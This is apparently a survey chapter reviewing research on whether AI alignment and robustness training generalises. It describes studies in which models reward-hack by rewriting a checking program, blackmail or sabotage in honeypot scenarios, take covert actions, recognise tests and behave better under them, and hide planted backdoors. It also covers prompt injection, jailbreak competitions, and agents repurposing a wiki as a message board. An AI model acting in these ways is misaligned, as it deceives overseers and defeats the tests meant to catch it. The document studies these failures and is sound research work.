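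*Countdown-Code* (2026) studied cheating with a task in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or rewrite the program that checks the solution. During training, the researchers gave two small Qwen models an instruction that pointed to the loophole, and the models cheated nearly 100% of the time. After the researchers removed the instruction, the models almost never cheated, so the cheating depended on the prompt. This is reassuring for ordinary use, but a user's prompt that happened to resemble the training instruction might bring the cheating back, and a test without such prompts would miss it.

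### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would make good behaviour carry over to new settings. Their main tests were three *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

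The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved properly. This had surprisingly little effect. Training worked much better when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. To get such answers, the researchers gave the model that wrote them an extra instruction, which they removed before training. In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the assistant. The user asked for advice in a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave a thoughtful reply. The table gives the approximate sizes of the datasets in tokens, the chunks of text that language models process.

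| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, proper behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on a small set of advice conversations gave honeypot results as good as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on honeypot-like scenarios did not improve the results. Such training can even leave developers worse off, because a test that resembles the training data no longer reveals problems elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had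 a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

The advice data differed from the other dataset both in subject and in how the researchers produced the answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

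In a counterpart to inoculation prompting, the researchers added an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved training answers. They report that this reduced misbehaviour more than training on the same answers without the instruction. This is probably because a model has to learn a stronger tendency to behave well when its instructions tell it not to, and it keeps that tendency when the instructions are gone.

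Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on generated documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, before any training on conversations. Training on a large, well-constructed set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they hadn't just memorised it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5.

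The benefits of the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, though this was a fairly gentle test because that training was itself aimed at making the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### Documents against a few conflicting examples

Training on documents of this kind, between pre-training and the later stages, is called *alignment midtraining*. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later training is less helpful. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The AI can either follow a charter, which gives each run to a qualified crew by rules such as who has had the fewest runs that year, or choose the cheapest crew.

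The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing one of these motivations. They fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. These examples fit both motivations equally well, as did the levels where the coin always lay at the end. In a second version, 2% of the examples favoured the motivation that the documents had not taught. They then tested the models on assignments where the two motivations led to different choices.

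| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents: followed the charter | Profit documents: chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| Both motivations agree in all | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favour the other motivation | 13% | 46% |

The 164 conflicting examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents because choosing the cheapest crew was right in all 8,192 examples, while following the charter was right in only 8,028. Without the conflicting examples, both rules fitted equally well, and the documents led the model to prefer the charter. How well each rule fitted the examples doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, though, since both motivations also weakened when 10% of the examples favoured each side and the rest were ambiguous.

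In conversation, the two charter models showed equal knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to express a preference for following rules over making a profit. Developers who only asked the second model about its values would have had no sign that it now usually chose the cheapest crew.

Whether such sensitivity is a fault depends on whether the documents or the fine-tuning examples taught the right aim. If the documents had taught the wrong one, it would be useful to be able to correct it with 164 examples. In Brown and Young's mazes, by contrast, preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. The practical danger in midtraining is that real fine-tuning data contain many small errors and accidental incentives, and developers may not know which behaviour these encourage.

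Midtraining also did little to make models follow rules that were left out of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned models on clear examples of only five of the charter's seven clauses, and all the models learned those five with or without midtraining on the documents. The documents raised how often GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and how often a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google did so from 26% to 37%. That gain came partly from worked examples in the documents, and it shrank when the researchers replaced the examples with general descriptions. In a second setting, an invented programming language called Python 4, fine-tuning on half of the rules made the models follow the other half less often.

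The effect of the charter documents also depended on the method of later training. In another Gemma model, the documents produced a 34% gain over a control after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gain was 8%, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

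In most conditions they trained only one model, and they acknowledge that leading companies probably have better methods. But OpenAI researchers had similar difficulties, finding in March 2026 that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason. Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, similarly thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This view is hard to reconcile with reading *Teaching Claude Why* simply as a solution, although good results on honeypots and audits are compatible with failures elsewhere.

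The evidence is more encouraging for failures that developers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which suggests that the gains weren't limited to the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic notes that the study didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where midtraining had the weakest effect.

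### Training a model to agree with itself

A natural way to make good behaviour carry over is to train a model to act the same way in related situations. In *consistency training*, developers train a model on its own outputs. For example, they might ask it a question several times and train it on the answer in which it is most confident. This avoids the expense of having people write or label answers, but if the model is consistently wrong, the training can reinforce its errors.

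Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, measured this by applying seven methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given a fault. Five methods generated answers for the model to learn from. The other two trained the model to ignore misleading details in a prompt, by matching either its answer or its internal activity to what it produced for a clean version. The table shows how often the fault became less common across all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points for the two matching methods.

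| Planted fault | Runs in which it became less common | Matching answers | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a false cue | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The matching methods are a form of robustness training because they make a model's behaviour less sensitive to irrelevant changes in its input. In earlier research they reduced sycophancy, but those models usually answered clean prompts well. The models in this study were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts, so the training spread the sycophancy to more situations. The effect depended heavily on the models' previous training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Meta's base Llama models but had almost no net effect in versions that Meta had already trained to follow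 instructions.

Africa and Mani distinguish two ways in which generated answers can change a model. One is selection among the answers to a single prompt. To see how it works, suppose a model flatters the user in 40% of its answers, and a method draws three answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If flattering answers always score higher, the method keeps one unless all three are honest, so 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the training answers will be flattering. If they always score lower, the figure is 0.4³ = 6%. If the score has no relation to flattery, it stays at 40%. In general, let M = 1 mean that an answer is misaligned and let s be its score. Selection makes the fault more common if

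P(M = 1 | score = s)

rises with s, and less common if it falls. Drawing more answers strengthens the effect.

The other way is a shift in the whole distribution of answers. A model that cheats on 60% of its usual tasks might cheat in only 20% of the answers it writes for new prompts or in a new format. Training on those answers would make it cheat less, even if the method kept all of them. Africa and Mani measure this shift with the KL divergence between the answers used for training and the model's original ones.

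Most of the evidence points to the shift rather than selection. For most combinations of method and fault, the probability of misalignment differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so selection could have little effect. In an experiment on reward hacking, two of the methods still reduced the fault by 17 and 22 points when they drew only one answer per prompt and so could not select among answers.

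Sycophancy was different. It fell slightly, by 0.7 points, when the researchers trained each model on its own single most likely answers, but rose by 4.2 points when they selected the most confident answer and by 7.8 when they had the model revise a draft. The scoring and revising steps therefore seem to make sycophancy worse. The proposed reason is that flattery follows one stable pattern, while reward hacking takes many forms that consistency training disrupts. In support of this, the answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, though this doesn't directly measure how stable either fault is within one model.

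Consistency training also made models more likely to help with harmful requests, which testing for these faults would not reveal. On a separate test of this behaviour, average scores rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and 489 of 494 runs got worse. The pattern for reward hacking reversed in the 70-billion-parameter models, though there were only a few such runs. The fault became more common, so someone who relied on results from smaller models might have chosen a method that made it worse.

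### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on training models to avoid *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of principles that ruled out such actions, then tested them on 26 evaluations unlike the training cases. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

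This looks like very good generalisation, but the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and they did so more often after the training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such statements from the reasoning and less common when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, which wouldn't help in ordinary use.

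Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test and does so 16% of the time when it doesn't (these figures are invented). If it recognises 20% of tests, its overall rate is about 13%. Training that did nothing except raise recognition to 97.5% would reduce the rate to 0.4%. A smaller increase in recognition would explain only part of that fall. Researchers can estimate the increase by counting how often the model mentions a test, but it may also recognise tests without mentioning them.

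It has become harder to check how far alignment training carries over. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Other training results are also hard to check. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised when it was being tested. A 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training can leave a deliberately planted bad behaviour in place while teaching a model to hide it better.

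### Telling a changed aim from a narrow response

When a model behaves well or badly in a new situation, training may have changed what it is in effect pursuing, or the situation may have resembled the training closely enough to trigger a learned response. The experiments differ in how well they distinguish these explanations.

| Experiment | What varied in training | What varied in testing |
|---|---|---|
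| Betley and colleagues | Whether code had flaws, and the reason for wanting it | Questions unrelated to code |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Permission to cheat, variety of safety training | Chat and agentic tasks |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Subject and quality of examples, use of documents | Honeypots, wider audits, the AI's name |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents, share of conflicting examples | Conflicts between aims, cost of the charter's choice, unpractised rules |
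| Africa and Mani | Planted fault, way of generating answers | Tests of that fault, general benchmarks |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Before and after training on principles | Unfamiliar scenarios, belief about being in a test |

Experiments that vary only the training data can show what caused a model to change, but not what the change consists of. Betley's classroom control, for example, shows that flawed code alone is not enough to cause the change. It does not show whether a model that gives sinister answers to unrelated questions has acquired a harmful aim or is only playing a villain. The model that sabotaged a detector for reward hacking is somewhat stronger evidence of an aim, because the sabotage would have protected its cheating.

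A model with a stable aim should also keep pursuing it when that becomes expensive. Only Baines and colleagues varied the price directly. Charter models fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples kept choosing the charter's crew as its cost rose. Those whose training included the 2% of conflicting examples chose it less often as its cost rose. An agent weighing two considerations would behave this way, but so would one with a set of habits that depend on price. The weak results on unpractised clauses suggest that even the first group of models had learned particular rules more than a general commitment to the charter.

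Another check is to change something that shouldn't matter. Kutasov and colleagues ran a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the name of the AI it was playing. The model misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as "Claude". They suspect that it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and, when given an unfamiliar name, fell back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. Some of its good behaviour apparently depended on playing the character called Claude, which matters because a company that builds a product on such a model may well give it another name.

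## Comparisons across models of different capability

Shah and colleagues set ordinary mistakes aside in Google DeepMind's safety plan, partly because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them. Some people hope more broadly that models will become both robust and aligned as they improve, without separate work on either. On this view, a classifier that knew what a dog looks like would ignore a faint pattern laid over the picture, and an assistant that understood its owner would keep the client's contract. Pessimists answer that attackers improve too, and that a model can know what people want without acting on it. Comparing weak models with strong ones is one way to test both views.

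### What a correlation across models can show

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. This was a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order.

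Correlations below 40% counted as low. For comparison, two capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people tend to prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
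| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three sets of attacks) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. The way the measure is defined almost guarantees a negative value in the last row, because a model with more biology knowledge gets more of those questions right.

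Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher scores as progress on safety without having done any safety work. The researchers call this *safetywashing*.

A high correlation can mean two things, though. If the benchmark measures the property it is named after, the property will probably improve in later models anyway, and safety researchers can work on something else. If it mostly measures capability, the property might be getting better or worse without anyone noticing. The study's "alignment" benchmarks, for example, score how much people, or AI judges imitating them, like a model's answers. A model with a hidden aim could score well on these benchmarks, so the 78.7% correlation gives little information about whether more capable models have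 better intent alignment.

The choice of formula can also produce a correlation with accuracy. The *Brier score* is a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, and lower scores are better. Across language models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A simplified version of the score shows how this can happen. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score adds a term for remaining uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right. This term is about 0.05 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. A third model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 99% is overconfident, yet its score of about 0.10 is better than the second model's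 0.24.

Low and negative correlations also need careful interpretation. With 26 models, chance alone produces a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in 20, so two of the three jailbreak results are compatible with no relation. The models came from companies that put very different amounts of effort into training them to refuse. If the companies with the most capable models did less of this training, resistance to jailbreaks would fall as capability rose even if capability had no effect on it. Rank correlations ignore the size of the differences between models. Five models that score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 out of 100 give a perfect correlation if their capability rises in the same order, though the best still fails nearly half the test.

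The result for flattery is harder to dismiss because Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation (−65.6%) in base models, which have only been pre-trained. Training on ratings from people, who like agreement, therefore seems not to explain it. More capable models may instead be better at working out what the user believes. Yet capable models did well on ETHICS, which suggests that knowing what is right and being inclined to do it can develop separately.

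### Size and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They used the same data to fine-tune Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam and judging whether film reviews were positive. They counted an attack as successful only if it caused an error on an example the model had previously got right, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't make it look less robust.

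Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same kind of attack was more successful against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference.

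Adversarial training worked on models of every size. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took more computing, so they used more in total to reach the same robustness. They also better resisted a slightly altered form of the attack. When the researchers altered it more drastically, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

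Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' costs. They estimated how much computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model that has had a given amount of adversarial training. Roughly,

attacker's computing = c × (defender's computing)^s

and s was below 1 for every size of model. With an invented value of 0.5 for s, a defender who does 100 times as much adversarial training makes the attacker spend only 10 times as much. This favours the attacker. But larger models generally had higher curves, meaning that the attacker had to spend more for the same amount of defence. If that trend continued, very large models would eventually cost more to attack than to defend. The estimate covers an attack that the defender had trained against, which is the easier case.

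Size helps more with accidental changes to the input. *FLUKE* (2025) made small edits to maths problems and gave them to three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The average "unrobustness" score across 11 kinds of edit was 10.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 3.8% for the 70-billion one and 5.4% for the 405-billion one. The score for spelling changes fell from 10% to 2%, but edits involving negation stayed difficult, at 22%, 17% and 18%.

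*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on text divided into unusual chunks before processing. On maths problems in several languages, accuracy with normal chunks was 44–45% at every model size, but the loss of accuracy from unusual chunks fell from 21% in a model with 4 billion parameters to 16% in one with 14 billion. A benchmark that used only normal chunks would not have shown this gain in robustness.

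### More time to reason

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model to resist the attacks in the study. In one test, the model had to answer a question from a web page that also contained planted instructions. More reasoning reduced the attackers' success to zero in most versions of this test and in many of the other tests. In a few settings, a little extra reasoning first made attacks more successful, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to do what the attacker wanted.

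These tasks had a clear rule. When attackers asked for information with both harmless and harmful uses, they kept finding wordings for which an answer didn't plainly break the rules, and more reasoning helped little. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who applies a clear law more reliably when given more time but needs someone else to fix the law's loopholes. In the terms used for the inbox assistants, longer reasoning improves robustness to attack under a given specification but doesn't change the specification.

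Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The improvement is useful, but an attacker willing to try a few dozen times would still usually succeed.

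*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit extends beyond OpenAI's models to smaller open ones, but that longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust if the reasoning itself became accessible. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training. Longer reasoning therefore seems to strengthen the effect of earlier safety work more than it replaces that work.

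Tests of released systems have had similar results. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers found little relation between an agent's resistance and its size, capability or reasoning time. This is compatible with the results of Zaremba and colleagues, who varied the reasoning time of a single model, because differences in safety training between companies' agents can easily hide the effect of reasoning time. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the expert effort this took differed about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Safeguards can therefore improve quickly when a developer works on them.

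### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a superhuman Go program, lost 97% of its games against an opponent trained with under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Lack of skill is a much less plausible explanation for these losses than for the vulnerability of language models, which still make ordinary mistakes. Go also restricts attackers, since an opponent can only make legal moves.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that the opponent that beat KataGo loses to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger that human players easily learn to spot. Human experts have since used the same trick to beat several superhuman programs.

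Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after blocking an easier one. Their first opponent, trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo wasn't searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and a new opponent trained against the patched program learned the ring attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more serious defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first, KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design. They tested each program against the known attack and then trained new opponents to beat it. The number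 of positions is how many the program examined before each move.

| Defence | Against earlier opponents | Against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Never lost to the original opponent | Lost 91% of games at 512 positions and 65% at 4,096 |
| More of the same training (May 2024 version) | – | Lost 56% at 65,536 positions |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost only a few per cent | Lost 81% at 512 positions and 42% at 65,536 |
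| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original opponent at 512 positions | Lost 78% at 65,536 positions |

The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. One of the opponents trained against the nine-round program used less than 5% as much computing as that program and won 81% of games at 512 positions, but only 4% at 4,096. Still, each program that withstood the attack it had trained against lost to a variation that a human would have found no harder to handle.

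*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that mixes the two designs. The network cut the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. However, these games came from an existing opponent, and Tseng and colleagues' results show that resistance to an existing opponent is weak evidence of resistance to the next one.

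In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence work, KataGo's developer explains why the fault persists. Rings hardly ever form when KataGo plays itself, and they vary enormously, so it gets too little practice at them, and what it has learned from other fights on the board doesn't carry over. A newer attack exploits a rule against repeating positions. This rule affects the right move so rarely that changing the rule doesn't change the network's predictions. Both faults are consistent with the fact that rare situations barely affect an average score, however skilled the system becomes.

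KataGo's goal throughout is to win, so these are failures of capability robustness and don't bear directly on alignment. They matter for alignment if a reward model or another model used in training has similar gaps, because training would then select for behaviour that exploits them.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that fails can fail the same way every time or differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether advanced models are more likely to pursue a wrong goal or to behave erratically. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error in two:

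error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If a model answers A 40% of the time and B 60%, its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). The bias² is the squared distance between this average and the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The variance is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. The table compares this model with three others using squared error, one of several versions the researchers tried.

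| Share of answers (A / B / C / D) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 60% / 0% / 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 40% / 20% / 20% / 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 0% / 100% / 0% / 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% / 10% / 0% / 0% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The first two models are wrong equally often, but the second is less predictable. Averaging several attempts reduces only the variance. If the second model averaged four attempts, its variance would fall to 0.18 while its bias² stayed at 0.48, and its error-incoherence would drop to 27%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging up to 32 attempts. However, an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't try again and take the average.

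The clearest finding is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This appeared in tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI risk. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the trend, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, perhaps because the model had more chance to correct itself.

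The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence (the share of error due to variance) stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Total error fell in both cases. Incoherence can rise even when both bias and variance fall. For example, if bias² falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

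Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that takes steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. From their experiments, the researchers predict that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

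There are two good reasons not to read the results as evidence about goals. First, as the last row of the table shows, a model that betrays its user in 10% of runs, in exactly the same way each time, gets an error-incoherence of 90%, even though rare, consistent betrayal is exactly what people worry about when they worry about hidden goals. Second, a model with a steady aim can still give scattered answers, just as a student who wants to pass an exam guesses differently each time on questions they can't answer.

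The choice of tasks also matters, because nearly all of them had a known right answer and Hägele and colleagues believe their training objectives were sound. They split bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. When the objective is badly specified, they expect the second part to dominate as models improve, because better training removes the other sources of error. For example, an assistant rewarded for an empty inbox would become more coherent as it got better at emptying the inbox. They therefore conclude that research on reward hacking and wrongly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

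### Which results fit which reading

The optimistic reading explains the results on difficult but ordinary inputs. More capable models repeat fewer misconceptions and cope better with misspelled questions. Among image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary photographs had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. The optimistic reading also explains why larger models learn more from each round of adversarial training, and why models apply a clear rule more easily when they reason for longer.

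The pessimistic reading fits the evidence better wherever somebody searches for a failure. Among 63 adversarially trained image classifiers in Ren and colleagues' study, the more accurate ones tended to be worse at resisting computed changes to the pixels (a correlation of −41.8%). KataGo remained vulnerable despite its great skill and its practice against earlier attacks. The pessimistic reading also fits the rise in flattery, where more capable models behaved worse without an attacker.

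Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking what would have corrected each fault. Ordinary training corrects faults that regularly lower a model's score, and more capable models have had more of these corrected. It has little effect on faults that almost never come up, such as mishandling rings of stones in Go, and it can strengthen faults that earn reward. Deliberate safety training works better on more capable models, but someone still has to do it and choose its target. A more robust model does not necessarily have a better target, just as the more robust image classifiers that Reznik and colleagues compared did not agree with people noticeably more often.

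Hägele and colleagues' results partly support both the optimistic and the pessimistic readings, since total error fell but larger models remained erratic on hard tasks. An erratic model needs different remedies from one with a wrong aim. Repeated attempts, checks and the ability to undo actions protect against scattered mistakes, but they do much less against a model that makes the same choice on every attempt. The studies of size and reasoning time mostly measured how often models failed, not whether they failed the same way each time.

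## Evidence from deployed systems and pre-release testing

Researchers designed nearly all the situations in the experiments above, so the experiments can leave out whatever the researchers didn't think of. Systems in ordinary use encounter real roadworks and people who act on bad advice, and when they fail, someone other than the researcher suffers the consequences.

Observing deployed systems gives weaker evidence about causes. Analysts can't compare a city that has driverless cars with an identical city that doesn't, so they have to construct a control group from the records of other drivers. The people who can rerun a failure with one thing changed usually work for the company whose system failed. The public also hears only about failures that someone noticed and chose to report. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language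 wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

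Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it counted as comparable. Still, injury crashes are common enough that chance can't explain a gap this large. Deaths are much rarer. At roughly the US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet with half that rate would have about a 20% chance of causing none, so even zero deaths would leave the true reduction uncertain.

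On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

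None of the freeway incidents would appear in a count of injury crashes, so the 82% and the ban are compatible. The average mostly reflects ordinary driving, so rare situations such as freeway closures barely affect it. But Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so a situation that arises once in 100,000 rides arises about five times a week. The cars also share software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next probably will too, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes.

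Driving into the closure looks like a failure of capability robustness, because it didn't help the cars finish their trips safely. The car that tried to pass the patrol cars is harder to classify. If it identified them as slow traffic, overtaking was a reasonable response to wrong information, much like the assistant's reliance on outdated records. If it identified a police roadblock but gave more weight to finishing the trip, its objective was at fault. Waymo could tell which happened by replaying the drive in simulation with the patrol cars correctly labelled.

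### Deaths and near-deaths in public databases

For most other systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents for cases in which someone died or could have died, and sorted them into five categories. The last column of the table applies the kinds of failure used for the inbox assistants, which are not part of Tuovinen's classification.

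| Category | Examples | Where the fault might lie |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Over 50 incidents, including well over 30 fatal crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving cars and about 15 military cases | Capability robustness, or a poor handover to a human driver |
| Essential services | A gunfire detector involved in a police raid that killed a teenager; a system for ranking liver transplant patients | Inaccurate predictions, or a proxy that leaves out part of what matters |
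| Hazardous guidance | Navigation apps that directed people to their deaths; an AI-written mushroom guide that reportedly put a family in hospital | Errors of fact |
| Algorithmic recommendations | Deaths by accident or suicide after people saw content on TikTok or Instagram | A proxy such as viewing time |
| Conversational agents | Two suicides; an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II | A training signal that favours agreement, or safeguards that fail in unusual conversations |

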